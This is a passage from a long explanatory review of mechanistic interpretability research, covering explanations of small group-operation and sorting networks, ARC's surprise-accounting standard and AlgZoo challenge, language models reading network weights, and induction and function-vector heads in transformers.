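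*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, extended the clock to groups in general. Irreducible representations generalise waves. A representation assigns a matrix (a square table of numbers) to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. It is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations. According to this account, a network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with each candidate answer.

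*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, studied networks with the same set-up and disagreed. It confirmed that the weights concentrate on particular representations, but found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, apart from one trivial case. Instead, hidden units seemed to sort the operations into cosets, such as all the rearrangements that move the first object to third place.

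*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) concluded that both papers had described individual units correctly but had not explained how the units worked together. It found that each group of units stores a small set of points that the representation permutes. For S₅, the simplest such set has five points, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions. Each unit corresponds to a pair of points, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 units. Another representation of the same dimension needs at least ten points and therefore 100 units, which would explain why networks learn it less often.

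The dispute also showed that passing a popular kind of test is weaker evidence than it seems. Stander and colleagues had supported their account by altering parts of the network and checking that its performance changed as expected. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network for which the coset account couldn't be right, and its performance changed in the same direction. The tests of the Fourier algorithm were more demanding because they involved replacing parts of the network with exact formulas.

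*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the theoretical analysis of training from addition to groups in general. But a network's representations vary with its random initialization, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still discover them only after training.

### Turning explanations into proofs

If researchers understand a network, they should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, uses this idea to grade explanations. A program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is wrong. A good explanation should make the program faster than trying every input while keeping the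 bound close to the true accuracy.

Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on S₅, which has 14,400 possible pairs of inputs. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry, running this network once gives the right answer's lead over the other answers for every input. The program then calculates how much the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones and counts the inputs for which this difference is too small to change the answer.

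| Method | Average time | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 2.20 s | 100% |
| Coset explanation | not reported | 0% |
| Shuffled-points explanation | 0.75 s | 50.4% |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Of the 100 networks, 45 didn't fit the explanation. In some, a quantity that should have been the same for every pair of points varied, and in others some pairs were missing. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers described, so without the attempt at a proof, it would have been easy to believe that the explanation covered them all.

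Modular addition has a similar gap. Nanda and colleagues described what goes into and comes out of the hidden layer, but left open how ReLU units, which can't multiply, produce the waves for a + b. Yip and colleagues showed that in pizza networks the units together estimate the area under a curve. Each unit has a phase φ, which shifts its wave along. Let s be half the angle of a + b, and t the angle of the candidate c. Up to scaling, the unit outputs max(0, cos(s + φ)), and its weight to that candidate is cos(t + 2φ). The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the units approximates an integral over all phases from −π to π:

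∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t).

The right-hand side is the wave for a + b − c. Each unit contributes one rectangle to the estimate of the area under a graph.

Yip and colleagues checked every input and found that the estimate was off by only 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. The bounds they could prove without checking every input were much looser, at 48% to 70%. Any bound under 100% shows that the explanation captures something, but these bounds cover only one layer's error and don't guarantee that the network's answers are right. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and many of these errors cancel out. Nobody knew how to account for the cancellation with little computation.

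The explanation didn't fit every network either. Of 151 networks with different random starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every unit that had a wave. In those 100 networks, the integral closely fit 82% of the frequencies.

This kind of looseness gets worse as networks grow. Suppose 500 units each have an error of up to 0.01. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel and add up to around 0.2. But a proof has to allow for the case where they all have the same sign and add up to 5. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies the build-up of patternless errors as a key obstacle. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks.

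ARC prefers to assume that errors are unrelated until someone points out a pattern. It tried this on the network from the original work on compact proofs, a small transformer that finds the largest number in a list, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But these estimates can be wrong if the errors have a pattern that nobody has noticed.

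## Very small trained networks that resist explanation

Nobody has fully explained how a particular trained network with 432 weights finds the second-largest number in a list, although a few lines of code can do the same task.

That network belongs to *AlgZoo*, a collection that ARC released in January 2026. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and were trained on four simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC put substantial effort into understanding the one with 432 weights but failed.

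### Two standards for an explanation

For ARC, explaining why a network performs well means estimating its performance mechanistically, by deduction from its weights. The estimate can be crude. If a network chooses among ten positions, someone who hasn't looked at its weights could estimate its accuracy at 10%. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

The easier standard, from ARC's matching sampling principle, is that an estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation.

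The harder standard is surprise accounting, which measures coincidences in bits. A coincidence with probability 1/2 counts as one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 counts as ten. The total surprise is the length of the explanation in bits, plus the surprise that remains after the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a logic circuit that has eight yes-or-no inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations.

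| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The last gate is an OR, and the circuit's bottom half is the negation of its top half | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing that a gate is an OR makes each TRUE output less surprising. The last explanation takes 23 yes-or-no observations about the gates, but it leaves nothing to explain, because the OR of any statement and its negation is always true.

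ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the bits of optimization used to select it. If training in effect picked out one network in 2⁴⁰, the limit is 40 bits. The limit is hard to know exactly, but it can't be more than the number of bits needed to store the weights.

A full explanation can therefore be long. If a network has memorised 1,000 coin tosses, a list of those tosses explains it fully, because the network also had to learn 1,000 bits in training.

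### A network with ten weights

The smallest network that ARC explains in detail reads two numbers, x and then y, drawn independently from a normal distribution. It has to pick the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. The network is recurrent, meaning it reads one number at a time and its hidden units carry information forward to the next step.

ARC also built a perfect version by hand, which is easier to follow. After the first number, its two hidden units hold

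A = max(0, x) and B = max(0, −x).

After the second, they hold

A′ = max(0, y − A + B) and B′ = max(0, −y + A − B).

Since A − B is always x, A′ is max(0, y − x) and B′ is max(0, x − y). The network scores the first position as A′ − B′ and the second as B′ − A′, and picks the position with the higher score. For 3 and 5, A′ is 2 and B′ is 0, so it correctly picks the first position.

After a rescaling that doesn't affect its output, the trained network's weights have the same signs but different sizes:

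A′ = max(0, y − aA + bB) and B′ = max(0, −y + cA − dB),

where a and d are between 0 and 1, and b and c are at least 1.

Suppose x is positive, so that A is x and B is 0. There are three cases:

- If y is above cx, only A′ is active. The network picks the first position, which is right because y is larger than x.
- If y is below ax, only B′ is active. The network picks the second position, which is right because y is smaller than x.
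- If y is between ax and cx, both units are active and push the scores in opposite directions.

There are three similar cases when x is negative. The network therefore divides the plane of possible inputs into six regions, and within each region the difference between its two scores is a fixed linear function of x and y.

Mistakes can happen only in the two regions where both units are active. There, the difference between the scores is a₀x − a₁y for some positive a₀ and a₁, and it always has the right sign only if a₀ and a₁ are equal. Training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can be wrong only when x and y differ by less than about 0.05%.

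We can turn this into an error rate by treating each pair of numbers as a point in the plane. With normally distributed inputs, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The mismatch tilts the network's boundary away from the line y = x by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two regions. The network therefore errs on about 1/2,048 of a radian out of the full 2π, or about 1 in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured. Estimating such a small rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

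ARC's tally of the surprise comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten weights and whether each of a, b, c and d is above or below 1
- 4 bits for comparing a₀ with a₁ in each of the four regions where only one unit is active
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

The 4 bits seem unnecessary because the signs already determine the answer when only one unit is active, so about 36 bits would be enough. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization, since training probably had to tune the near-equalities. ARC considers the network fully understood.

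### Why checking every region stops working

This explanation is close to brute force because it goes through the regions one by one. The sign of the first number creates two regions, and the second number triples them to six. If every further number also tripled them, a network that read ten numbers would have 39,366 regions. Even at one bit per region, the explanation would be longer than the weights of the 432-weight network, which take up 13,824 bits when stored as 32-bit numbers.

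The true number could be much larger. That network has 16 hidden units, each of which can be on or off at each of ten steps. This allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) combinations, although many of them can't occur. Checking every region would take far longer than sampling.

ARC's network with 32 weights has four hidden units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. It is too deep for pure brute force to count as an adequate explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate roughly matched the one from sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network too, but is less sure. The analysis also led to a handmade network with 99.99% accuracy.

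The exponential growth comes from the method of checking regions. A method that found what many regions have in common might avoid it, as using the symmetries did on a small scale.

### The network with 432 weights

The 432-weight network picks the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC couldn't check every region, so it looked for hidden units with recognisable roles.

Units 2 and 4 depend almost entirely on each other and on the newest number. At each step, unit 2 takes the value of the two units' previous sum, and unit 4 takes the amount by which the newest number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For the sequence 3, 5, 4, they work like this:

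| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The sum is the running maximum, which is the largest number so far, or zero if every number so far is negative. Unit 7 computes how far the newest number falls short of this maximum. Unit 6 does the same but leaves the second-newest number out of the maximum, and unit 1 leaves out the third-newest.

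These leave-one-out maximums are useful for the task because the position of the lowest one is the position of the largest number, and its value is the second-largest number. In the list 3, 9, 7, 5, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, while leaving out any other number keeps it at 9. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums, and it is right 99% of the time.

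However, the handmade network has 22 hidden units and the trained one has only 16, so the trained network can't be a simple copy of the same design. Most of the 11 units that ARC didn't decipher have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained units to handmade ones. ARC also ignored many small weights, and the resulting errors matter more for the more complex units.

Without an account of those errors, there is no good way to estimate the accuracy without running the network. The handmade network's 99% accuracy differs from the trained network's by 3.7 percentage points, which is about the typical error from running the trained network on 33 random sequences. Running it on 10,000 sequences reduces the typical error to 0.2 points and takes about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

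The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic estimate that matches sampling on this network. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggests averaging the error over many copies of the network with noise added to their weights. The challenge is harder because the network is 16 units wide and in effect ten layers deep, whereas ARC's successful estimates were for wide random networks with few layers. ARC notes that matching sampling is still an open problem even for random multilayer perceptrons whose depth grows in proportion to their width.

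### Partial explanations from readers

Two readers posted their own analyses in the comments on *AlgZoo* (2026). One found a simple formula that accounts for 99.2% of the variance in the activity of units 1, 6, 7 and 8. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The commenter said the analysis was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards, because it left out most of the other units and only partly showed how the weights produce the pattern.

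The other reader, Martin Keane, found that the network is right every time if all but the two largest numbers are set to zero. Its mistakes therefore come from interference by the other eight. With only two numbers left, the hidden units' activity follows a spiral over time, and the angle along the spiral encodes a position in the list. A correction about a quarter of the size helps the network distinguish the second-largest number from the largest.

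Another commenter asked Keane to turn this into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied with linear formulas, one for each pair of positions the two largest numbers can occupy, but wasn't sure they met the request. The formulas describe an easier case in which the network makes no mistakes, so they can't by themselves explain an accuracy of 95.3%.

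Nobody appears to have met the challenge as of early December 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano expects that if ARC's overall approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

### AI systems that read weights

AI systems may be able to help, since some can now work directly with a network's weights. Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of four small game-playing networks as text. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), the model named all four games without running any code. It also repaired a network whose simulated car drove into a ramp and stalled. After it changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights, the car succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

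Networks seem to get harder to read as they grow. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports Liu and Yang's finding that GPT-6 Astra, without tools, reliably read networks with 353 weights but did worse on those with 3,457.

A correct answer can also come from prior knowledge. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 per network. It correctly recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs, and noticed that the output weights split the ten classes into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed rearranged the classes, it still found the two groups, but it was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted because it relied on the usual order. When he scrambled the weights, its best guess was still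 CIFAR-10. Ahmed concludes that it combined accurate local arithmetic with memories of famous datasets, though most of his results come from single runs.

Recognising the task wouldn't help explain the AlgZoo networks, because their tasks are already known. Writing a better network wouldn't help either. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a network with 20,486 weights that GPT-6 Astra wrote for a version of the game Breakout. It scored 517, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of training. Like ARC's handmade networks, this shows that a good set of weights exists, but it doesn't explain the weights that training found.

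### Programs extracted automatically

Some small recurrent networks are much easier to explain. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that turns a trained network into a short Python program with no human help. It works in four steps:

1. It searches for the smallest recurrent network that learns the task perfectly.
2. It simplifies the weights with transformations that leave the network's behaviour essentially unchanged.
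3. It looks for a pattern in the hidden units' activity that represents bits or whole numbers.
4. It searches for the simplest formulas that describe how those bits or numbers change at each step.

For example, if a hidden unit takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5. MIPS can treat the values as the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5, multiplied by 1.5 and shifted by 0.2. In a network that adds binary numbers, the activity formed four tight clusters, which encoded the output bit and the carry bit.

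MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples alone. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo didn't.

This is good evidence that training can leave structure that an algorithm can exploit, but the conditions were favourable. All the tasks used whole numbers or bits, and Michaud and colleagues dropped any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly. The AlgZoo networks trained to find the second-largest number read real numbers, so there is no reason to expect their activity to form a few tight clusters, and the 432-weight network makes mistakes that no exact program for the task would reproduce. One step in MIPS also scales badly, because it matches clusters to bits by trying every possible assignment. There are 24 assignments for two bits and about 2 × 10¹³ for four.

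*MINAR* (2026) extended automatic extraction to graph neural networks, which pass information along the edges of a graph. From a network that had learned to find shortest distances, it extracted a minimal circuit for the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which repeatedly checks whether going through a neighbour gives a shorter route. In another network, which had learned two algorithms at once, it exposed a shortcut in the network's computation. Graph networks suit algorithms like Bellman–Ford unusually well, so researchers had a good idea of what to look for.

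By the ordinary standard, people have explained more complicated behaviour than anything in AlgZoo. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a recurrent network plans its moves in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Some parts of the network's activity represent plans to move a box in each direction. Certain weights extend these plans step by step until they reach a target or an obstacle, and others select between competing plans. This account of the parts is useful, but to meet ARC's standard, someone would also have to deduce from the weights how often the network solves its puzzles.

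### What kind of difficulty this is

The problems in the hardness theorems don't make the 432-weight network hard to explain. With 16 hidden units, there are only 65,536 possible circuits, and an ordinary computer could test each one on 10,000 sequences within about an hour. Keane found that removing almost any unit badly hurts accuracy, so the smallest faithful circuit would probably contain nearly every unit. Smallest sufficient reasons are no more informative. For the exact task, the reason always consists of all ten numbers, since changing any one of them enough changes the answer.

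So even if we could solve these NP-hard problems instantly, we still wouldn't know how the network gets 95.3% of its answers right. (A search over subsets of the 432 individual weights would be a different matter, with about 10¹³⁰ candidates.)

The network may have no short explanation. Something similar happened in a 2023 challenge set by Stephen Casper, which required people to recover the secret rule used to label a small transformer's training data. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked out how the network labelled its inputs, but not the rule. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, they argued that finding the rule was intractable because the network had never learned it, so the short description of the task did not describe the network.

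The same could be true of the 11 undeciphered units in ARC's network. Their weights may be a patchwork of adjustments that happen to work, with no simpler description than the weights themselves. Surprise accounting allows a long explanation, but the estimation method would still have to compute the combined effect of all those adjustments at least as efficiently as sampling.

It is also possible that a good explanation exists and nobody has looked hard enough to find it. ARC names six people who worked on these networks. The two readers who posted analyses worked in their spare time, and both made real progress. More people may soon have practice at this kind of problem, because Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* releases a small trained network to reverse-engineer most months, such as one that counts the distinct symbols in a sequence.

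AlgZoo could also be used to study how the effort of explaining a network grows with its size. Its networks for finding the second-largest number in a list come with different numbers of hidden units and different list lengths, and five more have the same design as the 432-weight network but different random starting weights. ARC has explained networks that read two and three numbers, by hand and with somewhat different methods, but has failed to explain the one that reads ten. These results are too few to tell whether the effort grows exponentially or whether explaining the larger network just takes a better idea.

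## Induction heads

Language models are far larger than ARC's networks, but researchers have found the same small mechanism in models of many sizes and designs. It continues patterns from earlier in a text, and finding its main components takes very little computation.

### How a language model copies

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each position in the text, it keeps a list of numbers that at first represents only the token there. Attention heads move information between positions by using these lists and adding to them.

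A head uses its weights to turn each position's list into a query, a key and a value. The query represents what the head searches for from that position, the key represents what a search can find there, and the value is the content the head can copy. The head scores only the current position and earlier ones. For each, it multiplies the current position's query by that position's key, number by number, and adds up the products. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives attention weights that add up to 1. If one of four positions scores 4 and the others score 0, the one that scores 4 gets about 95% of the attention. The head averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the current position's list.

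Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. A model can predict "Dursley" in three steps:

1. A head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token there. The list at "Dursley" now also records that the previous token was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer has a query that matches positions whose previous token was "Mrs", so it attends to "Dursley".
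3. The later head copies "Dursley" to the current position, which raises the logit for "Dursley" as the next token.

The later head is an induction head. The mechanism works for any two tokens A and B because it compares tokens rather than relying on a stored list of pairs. It normally needs two layers, since one head has to record the previous token before another can search for that record.

If "Dursley" has followed "Mrs" twice and "Potter" has followed it once, an induction head with very sharp attention gives "Dursley" two thirds of its attention. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that the same circuit computes smoothed versions of these counts when its attention is softer. Older statistical language models used smoothing to leave some probability for continuations that hadn't appeared.

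### How researchers found and tested it

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) discovered induction heads in small transformers with two attention layers and no perceptrons. They multiplied weight matrices to measure how much each second-layer head read from each first-layer head. In the model they analysed most closely, only one first-layer head had a substantial connection to the second layer, and it mostly attended to the previous token. The second-layer heads that read from it were the induction heads.

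Two checks supported this account. The heads still attended to the right places in a random series of tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help. The weights also showed that these heads tend to match identical tokens and copy the tokens they attend to, as the mechanism requires.

Reading the weights is much harder in models with multilayer perceptrons, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's logit. They studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing a head each time and measuring the effect.

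"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examines whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The paper measures in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

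Induction heads formed in the same period. The models became better at predicting repeated names in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix a position's key with the key of the position before it, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models normally develop little in-context learning, but they developed it with this change, and deeper models developed it earlier than they had without it. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning.

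They had no ablations for their large models, and they rated their evidence accordingly:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with perceptrons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

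A common cause could explain the correlation in large models. Perhaps models learn at this stage to combine heads across layers, and induction heads are only one result.

### What the search costs

The usual test gives a model 50 random tokens, then the same 50 again. A head's induction score is its average attention from each token in the second half to the token that followed it in the first half. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, scored every head in 12 models this way, averaging over 1,000 random sequences.

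The model with the most heads had 1,200. One run of the model computes all their attention weights, so scoring every head on one sequence only requires averaging about 60,000 numbers. This work grows in proportion to the number of heads, whereas trying every subset of heads would mean testing about 10³⁶¹ circuits.

The scores usually stand out clearly. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the top scores in eight small open models were between 0.869 and 0.978, while a random head would score about 0.011. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applied the test to speech models and found that heads had similar scores on random sequences and on well-formed inputs. Some heads are borderline, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) keeps every head above 0.3, drops every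 head below 0.1, and uses the shape of the ranking to decide about the rest.

The test is fast because it examines heads one at a time. That wouldn't work on the clique networks from the hardness proofs, where every vertex unit and edge unit is equally active and only the combination of units matters. In trained language models, single heads have roles that are recognisable without knowing what the other heads do. Training creates this exploitable structure, since a head with random weights is unlikely to score well.

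However, the test doesn't solve any of the hard problems. It closely resembles the problem of listing the units that respond strongly to one collection of inputs and weakly to another, which Adolfi and colleagues proved easy for every network. So the test is efficient on any network, and training makes the resulting list informative.

### Why training produces the mechanism

Theorists have studied this question with Markov chains, in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Each training text comes from a different random chain, so a network can't memorise the probabilities. It has to estimate them by counting what followed the current token earlier in the same text, as an induction head does.

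*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proved that gradient descent finds an induction head for this task in a simplified two-layer transformer. The first layer has to learn which earlier position to attend to. The proof shows that the gradient favours the position whose token carries the most information about the current one. In a Markov chain this is always the previous token, because older tokens can influence the current one only through it.

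Suppose a chain has two possible tokens and repeats the last one 90% of the time. The correlation between neighbouring tokens is then 0.8, and the formula in the proof gives a training signal of 0.8ᵏ⁺¹ for attending k positions back. The signal is 0.64 for one position back, 0.51 for two and 0.41 for three, so attention to the previous token grows fastest and eventually displaces attention to the others.

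If a chain switches tokens 90% of the time instead, the correlation is −0.8. The signal is still 0.64 for one position back and 0.41 for three, but −0.51 for two. Averaging over both chains cancels the signal for two positions back. This may explain why, in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* by Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), the first layer went through a phase of favouring positions an odd number of steps back, although only the previous one is useful.

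The proof by Nichani and colleagues relies on a strongly simplified training procedure, in which only one matrix in each layer is trained and the first layer is finished before the second is started. The remaining weights follow a fixed pattern that the researchers had seen in networks trained with fewer restrictions. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers with one head each can also handle chains in which the next token depends on several previous ones. But its proof that gradient descent finds an induction head is again limited to a reduced model and the simplest chains.

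Simplicity bias doesn't seem to help here. Edelman and colleagues trained networks that at first predicted every token with equal probability, then used how often each token had appeared, and then abruptly switched to using pairs of tokens. When the researchers changed the data so that single-token counts were useless, the networks reached the final solution faster, so the simpler solution had apparently delayed it.

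A theory of training can also narrow the search for circuits. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a modified transformer on a simple copying task changes the weights in only 19 dimensions. They observed that three of these account for the induction head. A follow-up, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider class of tasks. In this version, each dimension corresponds to a simple action, such as attending to the previous position. If a network's relevant weights start as a combination of these actions, they remain one throughout training. The proof assumes, among other things, that the weights controlling what each head copies are fixed. It also doesn't show that networks starting elsewhere move towards such a combination,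 though experiments suggest that they do.

Musat and colleagues used this to search a five-layer network with about 32 million weights. They had trained it to look up the token that followed a given token, then the token that followed that one. The theory gives 1,428 possible actions for this network, and a greedy search reduced them to seven. The search needs at most about a million runs and took minutes on one graphics processor. The seven actions alone gave the right answer 92.2% of the time, compared with 93.8% for the whole network.

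Four of the seven actions belong to the textbook induction mechanism. Those four alone gave the right answer only 59.4% of the time, so the textbook account was seriously incomplete even for a network trained only on induction. A second network needed one extra action and used different layers.

This meets much of the three-part test for easiness, because a property that theory predicts led to a fast search on a trained network. But the number of possible actions roughly quadruples with each added layer, even with one head per layer. By the same count, a ten-layer network would have about 1.4 million actions, and the greedy search could take about 10¹² runs. Searching models with many heads per layer could take far more.

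The starting weights also affect where the mechanism forms. In a three-layer network with one head per layer, an induction circuit can use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues found that small changes in the starting weights could change which pair formed the circuit. Researchers can reuse the template from model to model, but they have to locate the heads in each one.

### What a high score leaves open

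Heads that pass the test can do other things too. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that also helped translate between English, French and German. Another helped classify phrases such as "purple snake" by directing about 65% of its attention to earlier phrases of the same type.

The score doesn't identify the mechanism either. GPT-2 appears to have a second way of doing induction, in which an early head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position, and the induction head attends to the position after it. The score also doesn't measure what a head copies. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tried to trace induction heads back to the training examples that promote them, and did worse when it measured only where a head attends.

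A list of high-scoring heads does not give the smallest circuit. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter models. Models with a separate component for copying had only four, and copied better. Trying all 32,768 subsets of 15 heads would be feasible, but a circuit also needs the heads that record previous tokens, and probably other parts. When *Reading Without a Reader* removed the top induction head from a 70-million-parameter model, the model's copying score fell by 1.41, while removing the perceptron in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

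Finally, the test uses a sample of random sequences, so it can't guarantee anything about every possible input.

### Function-vector heads

The term "in-context learning" can also mean, more narrowly, learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. A prompt might list ten words with their opposites and then give an eleventh word. Researchers had often credited induction heads with this ability too, but Yin and Steinhardt found that it depends mainly on other heads.

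These are function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. Adding that output to a prompt with no useful examples can make a model perform the task. To find these heads, researchers give the model examples with shuffled answers, replace one head's output with its average output on correct examples, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes. This takes separate runs for each head but avoids searching through subsets of heads.

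Removing either kind of head reduced accuracy, but this didn't establish that induction heads matter, because the two scores are correlated. In most of the models, the top function-vector heads had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads, so removing induction heads often removed function-vector heads as well. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot.

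This doesn't contradict the earlier ablations, which measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap between the two types of head shrank as models grew.

Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads. In the models Yin and Steinhardt tracked during training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Some heads' induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction. A search early in training could therefore find a real induction head whose main role is different by the end of training.

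Later work supports the distinction. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing function-vector heads hurt few-example learning more than removing induction heads did in all three models compared. But in models that gained layers during training or ran the same layers repeatedly, induction heads eventually mattered more for predicting later tokens. Their importance also depends on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from three models predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance.

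### Copying words instead of tokens

A model may split the word "waxwing" into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Ordinary induction heads copy these tokens one at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found concept induction heads, which attend to a word's last token and copy the meaning of the whole word.

When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token induction heads in Llama-2-7b, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly. Disabling concept induction heads made the model worse at translating and producing synonyms, but not at copying nonsense. They also took the output of concept heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted it into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". The division isn't perfect, because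 some heads do both kinds of copying, and disabling token heads gave less clear results in one of the four models.

The standard test largely misses concept heads because it uses random tokens, which rarely form words. To find these heads, Feucht and colleagues transferred each head's output into an unrelated context and checked whether a word's second token became more likely. This test also scores heads one at a time, but designing it required first suspecting that models copy whole words.

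## Attempts to interpret large language models

Researchers can find induction heads by testing heads one at a time. To explain a whole behaviour, they have to find the combination of parts that produces it, and the hardness theorems are about this kind of problem. Most attempts have partly succeeded, so both sides of the argument can cite the results.

### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, can usually complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured the model's accuracy at 79.7%.

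Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They sorted the heads into seven classes, which work together roughly like this:

1. Heads in the early and middle layers, including some induction heads, register that "John" has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, John) use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
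3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

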